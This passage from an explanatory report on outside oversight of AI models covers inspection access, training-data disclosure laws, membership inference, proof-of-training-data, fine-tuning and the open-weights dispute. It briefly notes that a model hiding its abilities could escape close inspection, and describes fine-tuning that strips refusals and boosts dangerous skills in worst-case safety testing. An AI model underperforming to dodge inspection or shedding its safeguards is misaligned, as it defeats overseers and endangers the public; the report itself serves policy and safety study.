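Charnock and colleagues suggest basing the depth of access on how large an advance a model is. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access, and a step change for white-box access and comprehensive information. They think these levels correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not spell out what each standard requires. Most inspections would then need few resources. But someone has to judge how capable a model is before deciding how closely to inspect it, and a model that hid its abilities could be mistaken for a minor update and get the lightest inspection.

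## Inspecting training data

Even an inspector with white-box access cannot tell from a model's weights which texts it learned from. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and later examples change them again, so the finished model contains no record of what any one text contributed. Sometimes an inspector can get a model to repeat a long passage word for word, which suggests that the passage was in the training data. A failed attempt proves very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and that even determined attackers cannot extract everything.

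People want to see training data for different reasons. Novelists may want to know whether a developer copied their books, and private citizens may want to know whether the data includes their addresses. Someone comparing two models needs to know whether leaked test questions inflated either one's scores. An inspector who finds a hidden bias in a model will want to find the text that caused it. In each case, the model's answers can raise a suspicion, but confirming it usually requires inspecting the data.

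### Four grades of disclosure

How much of this outsiders can learn depends on what the developer discloses. The table simplifies a scheme from Shen and colleagues that matches the aims of disclosure laws with the least information needed to achieve them.

| What outsiders get | Copyright | Personal data | Leaked test questions | Source of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | Whether the data includes any protected works | Whether it includes any personal information | Whether the developer says it removed them | Almost nothing |
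| List of sources | Whether a certain website or collection was a source | Which sites and services the data came from | Whether a site that hosts the test was a source | Sources worth investigating |
| Searchable index | Whether a particular work appears | Whether a particular name or address appears | Whether particular questions appear | Passages that match the model's output |
| Full dataset | How much of the data is protected, and how often each work appears | How well the developer removed it | Reworded and translated questions too | Which passages to leave out in a retraining experiment |

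A general description of training data is of little use to authors. Nearly every large model has learned from copyrighted material, because copyright applies automatically when someone creates a work. A developer that admits this hasn't told novelists whether it used their books. To find out, they need at least a searchable index of the data. Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires developers to provide one.

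Even the full dataset leaves some questions unanswered. It can show that a developer copied a book, but a court may still decide that the copying was lawful. It also does not fully explain a model's behaviour, because developers can weight some examples more heavily during training, and a lopsided dataset does not necessarily produce a lopsided model. Inspectors cannot rely on spotting bad examples by eye, because data that looks harmless can still make a model behave worse, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

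### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must complete. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

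The template first covers the developer, the model, the languages in the data and the amount of each type of content. Developers report these amounts in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. The template then covers each kind of source, and ends with the steps the developer took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

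OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates how a leading developer completes the section on sources.

| Kind of source | What the template asks for | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the rest | Text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are licences, and for which types of content | Neither yes nor no; partnerships that may include access to non-public content |
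| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | No names; data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Web pages the developer collected | Crawlers (programs that collect pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The crawler GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; types of site but no domain names |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
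| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it; information about any others | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Anything else | A description | Examples created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |

The missing domain names matter most. Developers are meant to list them in the template in the form "example.com", but OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Website owners cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used their site.

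Under the template's rules, a public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. In the entry for public datasets, OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video, but named no large dataset for the last three. This can be complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets for each of those three types, with none above 3%. That is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask about it.

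The European Commission left some gaps deliberately. It does not ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets, and it requires very little about licensed data because rightsholders already know their own contracts. It also does not require a list of individual works. A small website would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, and the Commission only recommends that developers tell the site's owner on request whether they used it. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form properly, but will not check whether a specific work was in the data.

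The European Parliament has called for measures including an itemised list of the protected works used in training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). None of the laws and proposals in that study would require a developer to measure how much a work influenced a model's output.

### Compliance in Europe

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as an official summary.

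They scored these five documents on up to 242 points, for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can act on it). The summary for the Swiss Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document on Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about data from the web, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

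As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, nobody checked whether the answers were true. The scores can also be misleadingly high for a developer that has little to report. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness partly because it trained its model only on licensed data, which the template requires almost no information about.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The same researchers' tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 39 on 7 August and 80 by early December. It had graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. The French company Pleias got the highest marks, while no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI got above a C+ on either measure. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The prospect of fines probably persuaded companies to publish something,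 but it has not yet led them to disclose much detail.

The AI Accountability Lab also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which it could find none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol and four Granite models from IBM, which ranked first in the 2025 index. The list is preliminary, and some summaries may exist where the researchers did not look. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the form.

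### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially changed them after the start of 2022. There is no exemption for small companies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that developers must address:

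- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
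- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Several of the disclosures that California's AB 2013 requires need only a yes or no, and the law has no template to make companies' answers comparable. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility. The law also names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

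OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups the company's training data into a few broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one short statement for all its generative AI services, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. xAI, which is challenging the California law in court, also described its data in broad terms. Shen and colleagues compared OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and judged that none had been specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three, including some on how it acquired and processed data.

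Outsiders can at least compare a company's documents with one another. In its California document, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018, but its European summary gives March 2013 as the start for web pages, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI may have obtained older pages from someone else, or the earlier date may refer to when the pages first appeared, but the documents give neither explanation.

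More detailed lists would still leave out the developer's reasons. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people cannot contest a choice of data if they do not know why the company made it. For instance, leading developers do not explain how they set the order in which their crawlers collect pages. Earlier research suggests that this order can favour older, well-connected websites in English, which would affect a model even if the developer never deliberately excluded anyone.

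### Tracing an answer to its training text

When developers publish the full dataset, outsiders can search it for text that matches a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that does this across trillions of tokens for OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

The tool relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the dataset in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Because the index is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

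*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace matches a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion to text in its training data. OLMoTrace splits the biography into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest run of text that appears verbatim in the training data. It then adjusts the matches so they don't cut words in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. The remaining matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A user can then read the training documents that contain them.

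A match shows where the same words appear in the training data, but not that the model learned them there. Many documents probably give Dion's birthplace, and the model could have learned it from one that phrased it differently. Matches are more informative when the model makes an unusual mistake, because finding the same mistake in the data suggests where the model learned it.

Exact matching also works badly on altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it trailed by 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points on a score for ranking the true source near the top. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share.

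### Testing for a text in undisclosed data

Outsiders who cannot search the training data have to infer from the model whether it was trained on a given text, which researchers call membership inference. The method relies on models assigning higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to new text. The tester runs a passage through the model, records the probability it gave each successive word, and concludes that the passage was in the training data if the probabilities are high enough. This usually requires grey-box access.

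In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi and colleagues (2023) improved the test by looking only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, such as odd names and turns of phrase. Their method scored 0.72 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they had compared Wikipedia pages about older events with pages about events after the models' training. A program could tell many of these pages apart by their dates, without using the model.

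Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data do much worse when the training texts and unused texts are alike. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) compared training texts with unused texts from the same collection and found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) used trained comparison models to make the test stronger, but it still scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

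A test that scores 0.7 would be of little use in court. If its results for used and unused texts follow bell curves of the same width, and a judge accepts a 1% risk of wrongly concluding that a developer used a text, the test would detect only about 6% of the texts the developer did use.

One cause of these poor results is that most texts appear only a few times among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. Another is that it can be unclear whether a text counts as being in the data. For example, the data may lack a newspaper article but include other websites that quote most of its sentences. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models trained on data containing none of a passage's original word sequences still reproduced the passage by piecing it together from fragments. A developer could therefore train on slightly altered copies of a book, and an inspector who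 searched the dataset for exact sentences would find nothing.

Authors and publishers have better options if they own a lot of text or plan ahead. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) combined weak signals from many passages to distinguish the parts of a public dataset that a model was trained on from the parts it wasn't, without false positives. To use this method, a publisher would need similar text that the developer certainly never had, such as unpublished drafts. Publishers can also hide a unique random string, called a canary, in their pages before release. If a model later assigns that string a much higher probability than other random strings, it almost certainly learned from those pages or a copy of them. However, the developer may have filtered the string out, and it is too late to add one to a book that is already online.

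### Proving which data a developer used

A cooperative developer could give outsiders much better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure a developer can use to convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights.

Their work builds on an earlier idea called proof of learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which examples it used between them. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains it on the listed examples and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof. Different chips round numbers differently, so the results rarely match exactly. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer could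 try to exploit.

Checking every interval would mean repeating the entire training run, so a verifier would normally check a sample. SwaFlow, for example, has 386 published checkpoints, which gives 385 intervals. If a developer had secretly added data in one of 385 intervals, a verifier who re-ran ten at random would have less than a 3% chance of picking it.

Choi and colleagues add two checks that need less computation. In the first, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, so it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The second relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. By comparing checkpoints, a verifier can test whether the developer used a listed example when it said it did. Much of this effect fades later in training, which helps explain why membership inference on a finished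 model is difficult. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning, but a new attack may still evade them.

The verifier also needs the checkpoints and the data, which companies guard closely. Cryptographic methods could let a developer prove things about a dataset without revealing it, but Shen and colleagues warn that these methods rely on exact matches. Changing one comma in a text completely changes its digital fingerprint, so proving that a book's fingerprint is absent does not rule out a nearly identical copy in the dataset.

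Even a perfect proof would only connect a model to its immediate training data. It could confirm that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on text written by GPT-5.4, for example, but an author who wanted to know whether their work had influenced that text would also need to see GPT-5.4's training data.

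## Changing a base model from outside

Removing an unwanted behavior from a model requires changing the model, even after someone has found the text that caused the behavior. What Ferrari and colleagues call "technical modifiability" can mean either that outsiders change the model themselves or that they have its owner change it, for example through an order from a regulator or court.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model changes only that copy. This is enough for a hospital that wants the model to write better discharge letters, but it would be little help to a regulator worried about a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice, because the teenagers use the company's copy. The regulator could order the company to change its copy, but that takes legal authority, whereas fine-tuning a downloaded model mostly takes equipment and skill.

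### What outsiders need

To change a model themselves, outsiders need access to its weights, permission, training examples, computing power and people who know how to use them. How much of this they have to find depends on how the developer offers the model. Thinking Machines Lab offers models in two ways. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's machines. In July 2026 it released an open-weight model, Inkling (Ghaffary, 2026). The table compares these two arrangements with a fully open model such as Apertus.

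| What outsiders need | Company's fine-tuning service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on the company's machines | Free to download | Free to download, often with earlier checkpoints |
| Permission | A contract, which the company can end | A licence, sometimes with banned uses | A licence, plus any terms attached to the data |
| Data | Their own examples | Their own examples | Their own examples and the original training data |
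| Computing power | The company supplies it for a fee | They buy or rent chips | The same for fine-tuning; vastly more for retraining |
| Skill | Preparing data and checking results | Also running a large model | Also running the original training code, if they retrain |
| What they can change | Whatever the service allows | Any of the weights | The weights, and the data and methods behind them |

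Services differ in how much they allow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that Tinker users choose their own data, training loops and loss functions (the formulas that score a model's mistakes). The company can monitor what they do, maintain its guardrails and revoke access. These controls help prevent misuse, but they are awkward for an inspector, who would need the company's permission and machines to look for faults in its model.

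Open weights remove this dependence, but the largest models are expensive to run. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for any one token, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Inkling*. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up nearly two terabytes, so just loading it would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university departments have that many to spare. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect this expense to limit misuse of the largest open-weight models mostly to well-resourced actors, but it will also keep out many well-meaning inspectors.

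Permission is often the easiest part of changing a base model from outside. Inkling is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter a model and pass it on, even commercially. The two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have the same licence, but they also come with a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Low-rank fine-tuning

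Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training program also has to store a gradient and some running averages for each weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of the extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers that adjust their effect.

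Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. Low-rank fine-tuning replaces W with

W′ = W + BA

where A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. (In practice a constant also scales BA.) A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so the program trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. The 16 is the "rank" of the update.

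The product BA is a grid the same size as W, so the update can adjust every weight, but not each one independently. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that enter this part of the model into 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections to the result. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. After training, the user can keep BA as a separate file or add it to W permanently, in which case the new model runs as fast as the old one.

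On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also cut the size of each saved version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices, at rank 4. An inspector could therefore store a hundred altered versions of a model in little more space than one full copy takes, and get the original back by removing the update. Training ran only about 25% faster, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

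Such a small update works because the model usually has little to learn from fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a reinforcement learning run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each. If the model learns one bit from each attempt, whether the answer was right, the run supplies 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 update to that model had about 3 million trainable numbers. In the company's experiments, low-rank fine-tuning did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small to medium-sized sets of examples, but did worse when the dataset was too large for the update to hold. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in the method, though it reported this limit itself.

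Two models with equal scores can still differ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that low-rank and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures. A low-rank test takes less compute, but it may not show an inspector how a model would behave after someone else's full fine-tuning.

Retraining a model from the start costs far more than fine-tuning it. The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind OLMo, estimated that training its Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding staff. The model learned from roughly 6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1/600,000 as much computation, or two to three chip-hours, for around $5. Real fine-tuning projects cost more because people have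 to prepare the data and the first attempts usually fail, but a small research group could still afford one.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning is good at changing how a model uses its existing knowledge. It can reliably alter the tone and format of answers, the task the model focuses on, and which requests it refuses. It is less reliable for teaching new skills, where success depends on whether the model already has most of what the skill requires.

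Removing knowledge is harder still. Developers have tried "unlearning", training a model to forget something, such as dangerous technical details. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best of them. A person who wanted a model to forget their home address would face the same problem. The fine-tuned model may stop giving the address when asked, but it could still contain it.

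Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. Even ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, so the hospital with the discharge letters would have to check again whether its model handles a suicidal patient properly. Once someone has altered the weights, the developer's own test results are no longer sufficient evidence.

If a developer trained a base model on pirated books, fine-tuning doesn't change that. Someone with a fully open model could remove the books from the training data and train again, or restart from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them, if there is one. Neither is possible with only the final weights.

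Outsiders are therefore better at using fine-tuning to find out what a model can do than to make it safe. Removing a model's tendency to refuse takes few resources and is easy to check, but proving that a safety fix works in every case involves all the difficulties of inspection.

### Looking for the worst case

A developer that tests an open-weight model only as released will miss what other people can turn it into. Before releasing the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, the researchers played the role of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on chips but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

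The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The biology version improved greatly. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built a dataset to teach this. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of the four internal tests and one point above it on the other. On outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological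 threats.

Training on 264 security puzzles barely helped the cybersecurity version. No model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which a few hundred puzzles could not correct. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

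Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss dangerous training that they did not give the other open-weight models, so the real gap between them was probably smaller than it looked. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try putting back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training.

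The cybersecurity result also depended on the weaknesses of models in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A newer open-weight model with better general skills could gain much more from the same fine-tuning, so each release needs its own study.

### METR's review of the study

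OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to comment on the method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones, including better training data on laboratory procedures and a clearer account of how much of the improvement came from removing refusals.

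The sixth request was for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which OpenAI met only in part. It said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not show them to METR or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to withhold the weights.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations from METR that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider an actor with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then published the result. The review was subject to a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but at OpenAI's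 request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version.

Even so, the outsiders improved the experiment before it affected a decision. Once OpenAI had published the weights, anyone with enough money could also try to prove the study wrong without OpenAI's permission, although they would not have its training software. With a closed model like o3, they would need OpenAI's permission.

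Thinking Machines did something similar before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and had four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, test the models. The compliant versions performed comparably to existing open-weight models on chemical, biological, nuclear and cybersecurity tests. The company describes removing the models' refusals but doesn't mention training them to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, which is the more demanding half of OpenAI's method.

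### Models built to public requirements

Fine-tuning can't change where a model's data came from, so a public body that cares about the data's origin has to find a suitable model or help build one. Several projects have tried to build such models.

The Allen Institute for AI develops OLMo mainly so that researchers can study how training affects a model. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million for further open models, so keeping such a project going costs much more than the $2.75 million for one training run.

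The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus, first released in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even where an older archive still contained the pages. Training the larger model took around 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at the price assumed for Olmo 3. The project has since moved on to Apertus 1.5.

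GPT-NL is a Dutch project, with €13.5 million of government money, to train a model from scratch using only data it has a right to use. The research organisation TNO leads it with SURF, which runs the national supercomputer, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply articles in return for a share of any revenue. This arrangement respects the publishers' rights, but it means the project can't simply put their articles online for inspectors to search. Meeting a public requirement on copyright can therefore make a model less open.

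These models are less capable and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Inkling has about 30 times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3. A government could reasonably choose Apertus to summarise letters from citizens, and researchers can use OLMo to learn things about training that probably apply to other models. Neither gives anyone more control over the commercial models that most people use.

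### When "open" models withhold data or code

Developers often call a model open when they have published only its weights. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, 2024) scored more than 45 text and image generators on 14 features, including training data, code, documentation and licence. Many of the supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best, and the developers of about half the models analysed gave only generic descriptions of the datasets.

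The two researchers also noticed that the EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to exaggerate how open their models are. It excuses some open-source models from part of the paperwork, so calling a model open can save money as well as improve a company's image. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of their work, therefore marks each feature of a model as open, partly open or closed. A buyer can see when a model has open weights but closed data, which a single label would hide.

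Inkling's weights are available to everyone, but Willison still found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of its training data. Thinking Machines accurately calls the model open-weight. Its argument that open weights let people inspect the trainers' choices is harder to accept, because many of those choices concern data that outsiders cannot see.

Undisclosed training data also makes a model harder to modify. People who fine-tune a model often mix in some of its earlier training examples so that it keeps old skills while learning new ones. If the developer has kept those examples secret, people outside the company have to guess at a substitute.

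### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a model may take on legal duties for it. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

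Modifiers often cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case, the Commission substitutes 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for any other, and the threshold for becoming a new provider is a third of the substituted figure. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it must describe the data it added but does not have to account for the data the original developer used.

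Inkling shows how high this threshold is. According to Willison, it was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so training Inkling's 41 billion active weights took about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To pass one third of that, a company would have to train the model on another 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would fall short by a factor of 1.5 million.

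Smaller models are easier to push past the limit. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, a third of that would cost about $1.4 million, which the attacker in OpenAI's study could have afforded.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power and can add more danger than lengthy further training on legal documents. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They also recommend keeping the unmodified model for comparison. If a fine-tuned chatbot slanders a law professor, investigators can give the original model the same prompt to check whether the fault was already there.

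A combined test would be fairer to people who make harmless changes but less predictable, since a small company can add up its chip-hours more easily than it can foresee every consequence. Neither test would do much about people who deliberately remove safeguards and publish the result under a false name.

### The dispute over releasing weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because people will have made copies. It also cannot see how people use those copies or force anyone to install a correction. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the safeguards on the released version protect the public only from people who leave them in place.

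Tse and colleagues point out that a single professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and put the new version online for everyone else. Hosting sites can take down a copy, but people often upload altered versions without the original licence's restrictions. For these reasons, the framework calls for developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set a lower limit for dangerous abilities than they would for a model they control. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so these concerns do not come only from opponents of openness.

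The case for releasing weights is also strong. Hospitals and governments can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private data to a foreign company. Speakers of languages that large firms neglect can improve the model for themselves. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of weights they release but argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and later OpenAI. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

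Some of the best evidence comes from research on safeguards, where researchers using open weights discovered that a single direction in a model's activations can largely control whether it refuses, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines argues that the researchers could learn this only by studying the weights directly. These findings also help inspectors of closed models, because those models may well have similar weaknesses.

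Developers usually answer the safety objection by comparing a new model with what people can already download. If equally dangerous models are available, one more adds little risk. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this reasoning, and it's sound for a single release. But each new model becomes part of the comparison for the next one, so ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a great deal, without any developer having to justify the total. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well. The comparison also doesn't help the first developer to release a model more dangerous than the rest.

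Filtering dangerous texts out of the data before pre-training may be a partial solution, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats, far more than models given safeguards after pre-training.

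OpenAI got a less encouraging result. It filtered hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts, so the two results do not really conflict. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. It works better for biology, where much depends on particular facts, than for cybersecurity, where a capable programmer can work out a lot by reasoning.

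Developers can also release a model gradually. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines recommends similar stages, with hosted fine-tuning as a step between ordinary use and open weights. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence should let a model move to the next stage, or what should stop it.

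Staged access could provide many of the benefits of openness for oversight at less risk. Vetted inspectors could fine-tune a powerful model on the company's machines and examine its activations without the weights becoming public. But the company could end this access if it disliked what they found, for example by closing its fine-tuning service. It can't take back weights that researchers have already downloaded, which protects independent inspectors but also makes releasing weights dangerous.

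That protection is most valuable where the added danger is small, as it appeared to be for gpt-oss and Inkling. For a model with abilities like Mythos Preview's, a developer would need much better evidence than either company has published before making an irreversible decision.

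## How observation, inspection and modification depend on one another

Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* describes the three conditions as "nested" and "mutually dependent", and argues that observing AI systems is futile without access to them. Researchers who have downloaded a model can examine and change their copy for as long as they like, but may know almost nothing about how the company made it or which models the company runs itself. On Ferrari's view, this is a serious handicap.

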